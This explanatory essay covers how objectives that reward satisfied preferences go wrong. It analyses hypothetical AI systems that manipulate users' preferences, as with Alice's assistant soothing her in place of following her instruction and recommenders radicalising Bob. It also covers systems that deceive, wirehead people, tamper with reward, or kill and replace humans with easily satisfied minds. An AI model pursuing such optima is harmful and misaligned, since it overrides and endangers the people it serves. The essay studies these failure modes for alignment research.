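# Degenerate Outcomes of Objectives That Reward Satisfying Current Preferences

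## What is an objective that rewards satisfied preferences, and how can it go wrong?

A preference-satisfaction objective scores an outcome by how far it fulfils the preferences of some set of agents. Preference utilitarianism, a theory in moral philosophy, holds that people should pursue an objective of this kind. In May 2007, a user named DanielLC asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, whether, if the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe coincide, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences ..." Wei Dai (2010) quoted the question in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* and considered what a superintelligent AI with this objective would do. It might persuade people to be content with the world as it is, or it might kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

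Both results are degenerate optima, which are outcomes that score highest on an objective but defeat the purpose for which somebody chose it. The machine in Wei Dai's example calculates correctly, but the highest-scoring outcome is not the one its designers expected.

The objective reflects the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, which holds that what is good for people is getting what they want. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, counts it among the leading theories. Economists adopted it early, and Heathwood cites John Harsanyi, who held that in judging what is good for a person "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The essay *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) considers preferences as an alternative to happiness. If only happiness mattered, a government programme that wired people's brains for pleasure against their will might be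 a moral duty. The essay rejects this as repellent and asks whether we should maximise what people want instead.

### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparison that concerns value, not fact, and has the form "Agent A prefers X to Y." If a person can rank every pair of options and the rankings are consistent, a utility function can usually represent their preferences. Consistency here means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers.

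These numbers may represent only the order of the preferences. Tea, coffee and water can be 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and 1, and either set represents the ranking equally well. For an objective that adds up scores, the gaps between the numbers must also mean something. Decision theorists get the gaps from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of coffee and an even chance of tea or water, coffee lies halfway between the other two. This method doesn't show how one person's gaps compare with another's, so anyone who adds scores across people has to assume how they compare.

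To maximise is to choose the option with the highest number, and an optimiser is any system that searches for that option. A higher number means that an option is preferred, not that it feels more pleasant. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that they could not measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat preference as the basic notion instead.

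### Getting what one wants and feeling satisfied

The word "satisfied" is similarly ambiguous. In ordinary speech, a satisfied person is a contented one. Philosophers of preference use the word differently. As Zinke defines it in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a person's preference that p is satisfied if and only if p is true, whether or not the person knows about it or feels anything.

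Two cases in Yu's *Hidden Desires* (2022) show that people can get what they want without feeling satisfied, and feel satisfied without getting what they want. In the first, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it, so he gets what he wanted without feeling any better. In the second, a businessman wants the love and respect of the people around him and feels satisfied because he wrongly believes he has them. Milder cases are common enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, and who presumably gets what he wants while feeling hungry.

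Philosophers disagree about which meaning matters for a good life, and some theories require both the fact and the belief. The choice determines which shortcuts an optimiser can take. If the score depends on what people feel or believe, deceiving the businessman earns as much as winning him real respect, and is probably easier. The deception earns nothing if the score depends on the facts.

That is a strong reason to score the facts. But p is whatever the person happens to want, so an optimiser that can change the person can change p. Zinke distinguishes two ways to make a person's preferences and the world match. If Ann prefers an apple to the banana she has, we can give her the apple or make her prefer the banana. The principle that preference satisfaction is good does not by itself favour either option. Yu discusses a harder case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith, an Air Force pilot,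 has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or swallow a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to stay a pilot on Earth. If we only count satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the two options score the same. Most people would say that Faith should take the tests. Yu attributes this to the other desires a realistic Faith would have, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that are central to who she is.

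### How a machine comes to have such a goal

Engineers commonly give a learning machine its goal through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as an object that turns information about the state of things into a real number for the machine to maximise. The machine uses this number to learn a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. The best policy collects the most reward over the planning horizon, the stretch of future steps that count towards the total. The horizon matters because changing someone's mind takes time. A machine with a one-step horizon gains nothing from a persuasion campaign that takes a year to work.

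The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a single, fixed reward function R(s,a,s′). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ represents a person's preferences at a given time. The same event can then receive different rewards as those preferences change. Someone who has never run may rate a run at dawn as miserable, and a year later rate it as the best hour of the day. If a machine could cause that change, someone must decide beforehand which rating it should use.

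### Whose preferences, and at what time

The instruction "satisfy people's preferences" does not specify who the people are, at what date to read their preferences, or whether satisfaction is a fact about the world or a feeling. Philosophers struggle with the question of date even when no machines are involved. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen examines the positions a preference utilitarian might take on preferences people used to have, and finds that each creates new problems.

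Here w is a whole history of the world, and uᵢ(w) is the number that person i's preferences assign to it. Wei Dai's post contains three ways of adding up these numbers.

The outcome version counts the preferences found in the world the optimiser brings about. It sums uᵢ(w) over everyone who exists in w. DanielLC's problem arises because an optimiser that is free to choose w also chooses the people whose preferences are used to judge it. The highest total may then come from a poor world whose people are easily satisfied.

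The rolling version counts the preferences that exist at the time of each decision. The optimiser can no longer gain by choosing whose preferences count, because those people already exist when it decides. But the preferences change between decisions as people are born, die and change their minds, and Wei Dai argued that a machine with this goal would have reason to replace it with a different one.

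The fixed version of this objective permanently counts only the preferences that people hold at one chosen date. People born later count only to the extent that people alive at that date cared about them.

### Ten units and two houses

In a small example, a machine has 10 units of resources and two people to serve, each of whom wants a house. A house takes 6 units, so the machine can build only one. It can use 1 unit to edit a person's mind so that the person is content without a house. It can also use 0.5 units to create a small new mind whose only wish is already fulfilled, such as the wish that seven be a prime number. The objective gives one point for each being with a fulfilled wish and zero for every other being.

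| Plan | Cost in units | Outcome version, total | Outcome version, average | Fixed version, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build one house | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Edit both people | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Build one house, edit the other person | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Make 20 small minds | 10 | 20 | 0.91 | 0 |

If the machine serves the two people honestly, by building houses, it satisfies only one of them. The outcome version of the objective ranks that plan last. The winner by a wide margin is the plan that uses all 10 units to create 20 small minds and leaves both people as they were, wanting houses. Each unit produces two satisfied beings when used to create minds, one when used to edit people, and a sixth of one when used to build. Mixed plans therefore score lower than creating only minds. For example, editing the two people first would leave 8 units for 16 minds, for a total of 18 satisfied beings.

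Suppose the designers notice this and bar the machine from making new minds. The best total is now 2. The machine can reach it either by editing both people, which takes 2 units, or by building one house and editing the other person, which takes 7. If it has any use for spare resources, it will edit both people. Both then go without a house, even though the 8 unused units are more than enough to build one.

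Another obvious repair is to average the score over everyone who exists. Mass-producing contented minds is then no longer the best plan, because 20 satisfied minds and two disappointed people average 20/22, or about 0.91, while editing both people gives 1, the highest possible average. So averaging removes the incentive to mass-produce new minds but leaves the incentive to edit existing people.

The fixed version serves the two people better. It counts only the wishes they had at the start, which were for houses. Creating new minds therefore doesn't raise the score, and neither does editing a person's wishes, since the original wish still goes unmet even if the person no longer has it. The highest possible score is 1, and the easiest way to reach it is to build a house. The rolling version leads to the same choice here, but only because the machine decides once. Its problems, and some of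 the fixed version's, appear when time passes between decisions.

The prices are invented, and the result depends mainly on their order. It holds as long as creating a contented new mind costs less than editing an existing one, and editing one costs less than a house. If editing were the cheapest of the three, the machine would edit the two people first and then, with no one left to edit, create new minds.

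### Tiling and wireheading

If the same machine has ten million units, under the outcome version it makes twenty million small minds. Writers on AI call this tiling, which means filling all available space and matter with copies of whatever scores most per unit of resource. The copies might not resemble anything a person would recognise. In an essay against preference utilitarianism, niplav (2023) complains that philosophers underrate how strange the results of very strong optimisation are, and guesses that the being which most strongly prefers to exist might be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium. What the copies would look like is speculative, but the incentive to make them requires only a fixed budget and a score that adds up across copies.

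Wireheading is a different shortcut, which raises a measure of reward or satisfaction by acting on whatever produces the measure instead of on the world it should track. The word goes back to an experiment on rats at McGill University. James Olds had connected a rat to an electrode and set it loose in an open field, where, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner published the results of later tests with a lever in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats would press the lever continually for nothing more than a brief pulse to the septal area of the brain.

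Papers on AI tend to add that the rats forgot to eat. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) more carefully attributes this to later experiments, in which rats given a choice between food and stimulation chose stimulation to the point of starvation. The name "wireheading" came later still, from science-fiction writer Larry Niven, whose 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* features people addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain.

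The rats may not have enjoyed themselves. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* notes that the electrodes may have produced craving rather than pleasure, so that the animal badly wanted the next pulse but got little from it. An observer who counted lever presses as a sign of contentment would then have been measuring craving. The same doubt applies to any attempt to infer satisfaction from behaviour.

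In AI research, wireheading usually involves the machine's own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as an agent manipulating the apparatus that measures its reward, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies the word to learning agents that can refill their own reward signal. Tomasik (2014) suggests that a machine is prone to wireheading if it judges an action by the standard it will have afterwards rather than the one it has beforehand. The same distinction separates the outcome version of the objective, which uses the preferences people will have after the action, from the fixed version, which uses the ones they have before it.

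A machine with a preference-satisfaction objective may stimulate people's brains through an implanted wire. If its score depends on how satisfied people feel, this is an efficient way to raise it. If the score depends on whether people get what they want, stimulating someone who does not want it does not raise the score, at least at first. But a person who hated the idea might, once the stimulation began, want more than anything for it to continue. The outcome version of the objective would count that new preference as satisfied for as long as the stimulation lasted. The fixed version would count the person's earlier refusal, provided its date was set before the operation.

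## Why would it pay to change what people want?

The machine with 10 units of resources could edit a mind by using a fixed number of them, but no set amount will influence a real person. Influence takes time, people often resent it while it is happening, and any gain comes later. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how a person's reactions add up over many steps as that person changes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues at UC Berkeley, begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raised her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice goes back to eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied.

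### A decision process in which preferences change

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the ordinary Markov decision process to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the sets of states S and actions A, and adds a set Θ of possible states of the person's mind, with a reward function R_θ for each. Each θ includes everything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the machine's action can change the person's mind as well as the world.

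The category θ is broad because the available methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate settled preferences from moods, biases or false beliefs. A machine that relies on such a method can therefore gain by changing any of these.

To settle which θ does the scoring, the designer needs an objective U(ξ), which gives a number to a whole trajectory ξ, the full record of what happened in the world and in the person's mind. The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step:

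U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here H is the horizon and θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t. The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it, but it scores later steps by preferences that the machine may have helped to produce. In that respect it resembles the outcome version, spread out over time. Under the rolling version, a plan gains nothing from approval that the person would give only after changing.

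Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already pursue roughly the real-time objective. These systems try actions and adjust to the reward they bring. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

It is mathematically possible to treat the person's mind as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the designer must still decide how that function should score an event that the person would judge differently in two states of mind.

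### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His scores for a single step depend on his outlook at the time:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob | −100 | 100 |

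If the system always does nothing, it earns 10H over H steps. If it always shows the content, it loses 100 at the first step, because original Bob hates it, and earns 100 at every later step, for a total of 100H − 200.

With one step, influence scores −100 against 10 for doing nothing. With two steps it scores 0 against 20, and with three steps 100 against 30. Over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. Influence therefore pays from a horizon of three steps. (One of the paper's appendix tables puts Bob's threshold at two steps, which does not fit these scores.)

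The two Bobs disagree about more than their own moments. Original Bob would reject the content even for times when he had become a believer, and altered Bob would want it even for times when he had stopped being one. If each judges all three steps, the totals are these:

| Plan for three steps | Judged by original Bob | Judged by altered Bob | Real-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
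| Always show the content | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every state of mind the person could reach. Formally, no policy π maximises the expected sum of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for every θ in Θ. An ordinary Markov decision process is never normatively ambiguous, because it has only one reward function.

The real-time objective still favors one version of Bob over the others. Each version scores only the steps at which he exists, and the machine controls how many steps that is, so the original Bob can end up scoring one step out of three, or one out of a thousand.

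A defender of the objective can reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This defence assumes that well-being adds up over time and that the scores of the two Bobs share a common scale. Both assumptions are contested, and the second raises the same difficulty as comparing the satisfactions of two different people.

Perhaps original Bob's −100 is too small, given that he would lose his outlook for good. If his objection grew with the horizon, influencing him would stop being worthwhile. But altered Bob could raise his own numbers for the same reason, and Carroll and colleagues point out that each would then keep raising his numbers above the other's without end.

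The defender faces a harder case when the person's earlier and later selves agree. Suppose a person scores inaction by the machine at 5 and influence at 0 before a change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 after it. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The change raises every score by 20 without reordering the person's preferences, and a machine that maximizes the total score will bring it about against the wishes of both selves. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the person could be seen as happier and the machine as having done well, but they think the machine should respect a preference both selves share.

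A system scored on clicks can gain by changing users without making them any more pleased. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) considers a system that selects posts to maximise clicks, and observes that a more emotional user may be easier to predict. Better predictions bring more clicks, so the system can gain by making users more emotional. This incentive exists only if the posts affect the user's opinions and the changed opinions affect the system's score. The paper suggests removing the second effect by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, which is a form of the fixed version.

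### What counts as influence

People change their minds even when no machine influences them, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the machine always does nothing. The natural reward evolution, P(ξ^θ | π_noop), describes how the person's mind would then develop, where ξ^θ is the sequence of states of mind θ₀, θ₁ and so on. It is a probability distribution because a person's development may involve chance. A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution.

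An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's development alone, the machine can get the top score without influence, so the objective does not meet the definition.

This definition also covers side effects. An objective that rewards a machine only for acting at random gives a score that does not depend on anybody's mind, but it still creates an influence incentive in this sense if random actions happen to change people. Research on incentives with causal diagrams, such as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, uses a narrower definition, which requires that changing the person be a means to a higher score. The broader definition is more cautious, since an accidental change can harm someone as much as one made to raise the score.

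Its weak point is the baseline. A news feed has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples, but admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The "natural" outcome is also not necessarily good, since Bob might have found the same conspiracy theories without the machine.

### When influence must eventually pay

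Bob's case depends on particular numbers. Theorem 1 of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a general condition under which the real-time objective creates an incentive to influence what people want.

The theorem concerns a person with two possible states of mind, the original θ₀ and an altered θ₁. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step if the machine follows policy π for ever, starting from world state s and state of mind θ. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world, s′ the state just after the machine has changed the person, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

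r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε, where the maximum is over all π₀ in Π₀

If the machine can get more reward per step in the long run with the altered person than it ever could with the original one, then every policy that maximises U_RT changes the person, provided the planning horizon is long enough.

The machine may lose reward during the fixed number of steps it needs before it can influence what people want. After that, it gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds any fixed loss. In Bob's case, influence is 110 points behind after the first step and then catches up by 90 points a step, so it is 20 behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three. If original Bob scored the first exposure at −1,000 instead of −100, influence would still come out ahead, but only with a horizon of at least thirteen steps.

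The full proof also has to show that the long-run averages exist, and for this it relies on the world being finite and free of chance. In such a world, a machine that follows a fixed rule must eventually return to an earlier situation, and from then on it repeats the same loop. The long-run average is the average over that loop, and whatever happened before the loop doesn't affect it.

The theorem assumes that the person changes only if the machine takes a particular action, that this action always works, and that the person can never change back. These assumptions rarely hold for real people. They don't hold for Bob, whose original outlook returns if the machine does nothing, yet the machine still gets more reward by influencing him. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for an incentive but not necessary.

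The long-run advantage must be strict. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence earns 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone earns a small first reward and then alternates between 2 and 0. Both average 1 in the long run, but influence is best for every odd horizon and inaction is best for every even one.

The objective also gives distant steps full weight. A machine that discounted future reward steeply enough might never make up for a large initial loss. The theorem also describes the best policies, which a system with limited training may not find. Within those limits, the condition is easy to meet. It requires only one reachable version of the person who is easier to please in the long run, as Alice was once she stopped worrying about her health.

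### How far ahead the machine plans

The theorem seems to support using short horizons, which some researchers have proposed as a safeguard. Others have found influence incentives in systems that plan only one step ahead, or have suggested that longer horizons can remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, both helpful and harmful, because some take many steps. For example, a tutor that plans only one step ahead can't teach a difficult subject.

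A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing Bob. With a short horizon, the system can still change Bob, since that takes only a single step, but it would lose more reward than it gained.

Clickbait shows the opposite effect, in which a longer horizon makes influence less attractive. A misleading headline gets a click now, but the user becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and engages less afterwards. Suppose news gives a reward of 5 with a trusting user and 1 with a disillusioned one, while clickbait gives 8 with a trusting user, who then stays disillusioned. A machine with a one-step horizon shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 5 and the later drop in engagement falls outside its horizon. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news gives a total of 9, while news twice gives 10.

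Even the two-step machine does better by showing news first and clickbait last, for a total of 13. It gains from clickbait at the final step because there is no later step where losing the user's trust would matter. A machine that makes a new two-step plan at every step never reaches a final step, so it keeps showing news. Two systems with the same nominal horizon can therefore treat users differently.

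YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues the test succeeded. But a horizon long enough to show the drawbacks of clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn how to get users addicted, so adjusting the horizon to remove one kind of influence can introduce another.

As the horizon grows, even a single kind of influence can go from scoring worse than inaction to scoring better, then back to worse. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step as its effect wears off. With a one-step horizon, the machine cannot change the person at all. Influence scores worse than inaction for horizons of two to five steps, better for six to fifteen, and worse again from sixteen on.

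A recommender may also come to act as if it plans further ahead than its engineers designed it to. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video without planning ahead, but it chose by predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will converge on the policy a long-horizon planner would find. Real predictions contain errors and audiences shift, so how closely actual recommenders approach that policy is an open question.

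### Education, persuasion and manipulation

Influence need not be bad. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Moral education tries to cultivate fairness and self-control, and public health programmes try to make people stop wanting cigarettes. AI systems can have this kind of effect too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which brief dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few people would call this a failure, though it is the reverse of what happened to Bob.

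Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show that nothing in the DR-MDP distinguishes good influence from bad. Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores, and the actions' effects on her state of mind, are the same as in Bob's case. With a horizon of three steps or more, the real-time objective therefore favours nudging Diana for the same reason it favours showing Bob conspiracy content.

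Many people would approve of the trainer but object to what happens to Bob. A machine that might face either situation, and is given only the states, actions, transitions and rewards, must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Some people would object to the trainer too, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left in peace, and the information given to the machine doesn't capture that disagreement either.

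A designer could add to the description whatever distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the content is true, but somebody would first have to decide which facts matter and then measure them in every situation the machine might meet. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by Carroll and others, proposes looking at whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether it causes harm. The DR-MDP describes the incentive well, but it has no built-in way to represent covertness. If the trainer got Diana off the couch by inventing a warning from her doctor, every score could stay the same.

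Whether the person agrees to the change also matters. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes of preference from outright manipulation. They stress meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against a blanket ban on recommenders changing their users' preferences, because users often consent to such changes. On this view, a system should learn which changes a user would welcome.

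A DR-MDP can express such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions score events, not changes in a person's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that a person can score those changes too. Original Bob could then give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist, even if he might enjoy it afterwards. Altered Bob might give the same change a high score, and the designer would still have to choose whose score to use.

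## Why would it pay to create or replace beings?

Changing a person takes time and may lower the machine's score at first, as it did with Bob. A machine that can build minds avoids both problems because it chooses a new mind's preferences in advance. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest the wish that at least fourteen stars exist, which is as easy to meet as the earlier one about seven being a prime number.

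Whether a new mind with only this wish adds anything of value depends on how we interpret preference utilitarianism. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, debated two interpretations. On the satisfaction interpretation, as McNaughton and Garrard (1996) summarise it, the satisfaction of preferences has value. On the object interpretation, the things people prefer have value. If people want the rain forests to survive, the object interpretation places value in the forests, while the satisfaction interpretation places it in the match between the forests and the wish. A new mind that wants fourteen stars adds one more match but no more stars, so creating it adds value only on the satisfaction interpretation. The outcome version of the objective formalises that interpretation.

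### Satisfaction per unit of resource

Let v_k be the score from one being of kind k, and c_k the resources needed to make and maintain it. With a budget R, the machine chooses how many of each kind to make, n_k, so as to maximise

Σ n_k v_k, subject to Σ n_k c_k ≤ R

Each unit spent on kind k buys v_k/c_k points. Moving a unit from a kind with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio always raises the total, so the best plan spends everything on the kind with the highest ratio and scores R × max(v_k/c_k), ignoring any remainder too small for another copy. The result is tiling, because the millionth copy earns as much as the first. The same arithmetic would apply to smiley faces if the objective counted those. (In research on self-modifying AI, "tiling agents" means something else: agents that build successors which reason and choose by the same standards, so that the pattern repeats from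 one generation to the next.)

People who already exist use resources too. Suppose that keeping each of the two people in the earlier example alive takes 3 units, which the machine could reclaim by killing them. It would then have 16 units instead of 10, enough for 32 small minds instead of 20. Even if both people already owned houses and wanted nothing more, they would contribute only 2 points, while the 12 extra minds would contribute 12. Replacing a being raises the score whenever that being uses resources less efficiently than the best alternative, even if it is satisfied.

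Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary" and list nine ways a digital mind might become one. Software is quick to copy, and a digital mind needs no food or housing. In their illustration, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer hardware also switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Some of the nine ways depend on a particular theory of well-being. For example, having preferences that are easy to satisfy matters only if satisfying preferences is good in itself. But Shulman and Bostrom need only one of the nine to work.

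### What the winning mind would be like

The winner depends on how the objective measures v. If every satisfied being counts as one, the winner is whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still qualifies as a being with preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay discusses whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees "prefers" that temperature, and allows for giving the thermostat an extremely tiny weight. An objective that counted it as one would favour a universe of thermostats at the right temperature. Designers could require more, such as emotions or approval of one's own desires, but the winner would then be the mind that met the requirement with the fewest resources. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet most such requirements, with virtual versions of love and achievement supplied on demand.

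If every satisfied preference counts, the highest score comes from whatever holds the most satisfied preferences per unit of resource. Some preferences are already satisfied, and Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, gives the example of an adult's desire to live past the age of five. People have desires like this. Hemmerich recalls wanting a beautiful equation, Euler's identity, to be true before learning that mathematicians had proved it. The machine could also raise its score without creating anyone, by giving everyone alive the preference that 2 + 2 = 4.

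Weighting preferences by strength requires a common scale for different beings' utility functions, and there isn't one. A machine that compared the raw numbers could build a mind with one satisfied preference and multiply all of that mind's utilities by a trillion without changing any of the mind's choices. Since the multiplier could be any size, v/c would have no upper limit.

The usual fix is to rescale everyone's preferences so that the worst possible outcome scores 0 and the best scores 100. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay tests this on a being whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. The sixty-third cookie raises this being's score from 0 to 100, the same difference as between a human being tortured to death and living a fulfilling life. Because rescaling gives every being the same maximum, the objective still favors whichever being takes the fewest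 resources to satisfy.

The strength of a preference could also be measured by how intensely it is felt, which would favour minds with extreme emotions. *How Much Should We Give a Joymachine?* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI whose joys are a hundred times more intense than ours, run a hundred times faster and occupy a hundred times as many parallel streams, for a combined factor of a million. Strong desires needn't bring joy, though. niplav considers selecting embryos for a strong preference for having been born, and guesses that the resulting people wouldn't be much happier than we are now.

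If the score rises with a mind's size or complexity, the outcome depends on how fast it rises relative to the resources the mind uses. Suppose a mind that uses c units of resources scores v = c^a, so its score per unit is v/c = c^(a−1). With a = 0.5, a mind that uses 100 units scores 10, while a hundred minds that use 1 unit each score 100 in total. With a = 2, the single large mind scores 10,000 and the hundred small ones still score 100. So the machine makes either the smallest minds that qualify or one as large as its resources allow. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would make human-sized minds only if the score per unit happened to peak at our scale. Even then, it would be unlikely to use the human design, since much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, and blind people seem to be no less aware than anyone else.

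### Totals, averages and frustrations

Which plan wins depends on how the objective combines the scores of different beings. The table assumes that each action uses the same number of units as before, and that killing a person uses none and returns 3. It counts only beings alive at the end. The last column counts the two original people by the preferences they end up with.

| Plan | Total satisfied | Average | Frustration only | Original people only |
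|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build one house | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Edit both people | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave both as they are, make 20 minds | 20 | 0.91 | −2 | 0 |
| Kill both, make 32 minds | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill both, make nothing | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Replacing beings produces a much higher total score than keeping the existing ones. Replacement still scores higher after subtracting a point for each frustrated being, a method Hemmerich calls differentialism when it is applied to the desires of one person.

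Maximising the average still rewards editing or killing a dissatisfied person. Killing both people and making a single contented mind achieves a perfect average with the fewest resources, half a unit. Adding beings who are satisfied, but slightly less so than everyone else, also lowers the average. This can lead to what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, which Eckersley describes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. If 100 people each have a welfare of 10, adding one tortured person at −10 lowers the average to 9.8, while adding 100 people at 9 lowers it to 9.5. An average-maximiser forced to choose would add the tortured person because that lowers the average less.

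Whether replacing people scores better than editing them can depend on whether the dead still count. Wei Dai's formula for the outcome version in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* covers a world's whole history, so killing people doesn't remove them from the sum. If the two dead people are counted with their wishes unmet, killing them and making 32 minds gives an average of 32/34, or 0.94, and a frustration score of −2. Editing does better on both measures. But the total is still 32, so counting the dead doesn't make replacement score any worse under an objective that adds up satisfactions.

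The "frustration only" column follows antifrustrationism, a view that the philosopher Christoph Fehige defends. Hemmerich writes it for one person as

W = −Σ D(x)(1 − S(x))

where D(x) is the strength of the desire for x and S(x) is the degree to which it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. A fully satisfied desire contributes zero, exactly as if it had never existed. In Fehige's words, we have "no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

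This removes any reward for tiling. But no population can score above zero, and an empty world scores zero. Unless a machine could guarantee that everyone would be completely satisfied for ever, it would expect a higher score from a world with no one in it. If the preferences of the dead count, killing everyone lowers the score by frustrating their wish to go on living, but the machine would still gain if later generations would have had even more frustrated wishes. It could also empty the world without killing anyone, by preventing births.

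Critics make a similar argument against negative utilitarianism, a family of views that puts reducing suffering or other harms first. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, calls it the most common argument against such views and notes that the people who make it are often traditional utilitarians. Traditional utilitarianism has a parallel problem, since it implies that it would be right to kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new ones whose total well-being is slightly greater. The forum post *how do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought* quotes this case from Knutsson.

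Peter Singer once suggested softening antifrustrationism by adding a constant L to each individual's score, so that a life with a few frustrated wishes could still have a positive score. Hemmerich objects that the constant is ad hoc. The constant also brings tiling back if the machine sums over individuals, because every new mind without frustrations now adds L.

Antifrustrationism doesn't discourage editing desires, since losing an unmet desire scores as well as fulfilling it. In one of Hemmerich's cases, Beth is in prison and longs to be free. She can escape through a tunnel that will probably work, or take a pill that is certain to end her longing, and the pill scores higher because of that certainty.

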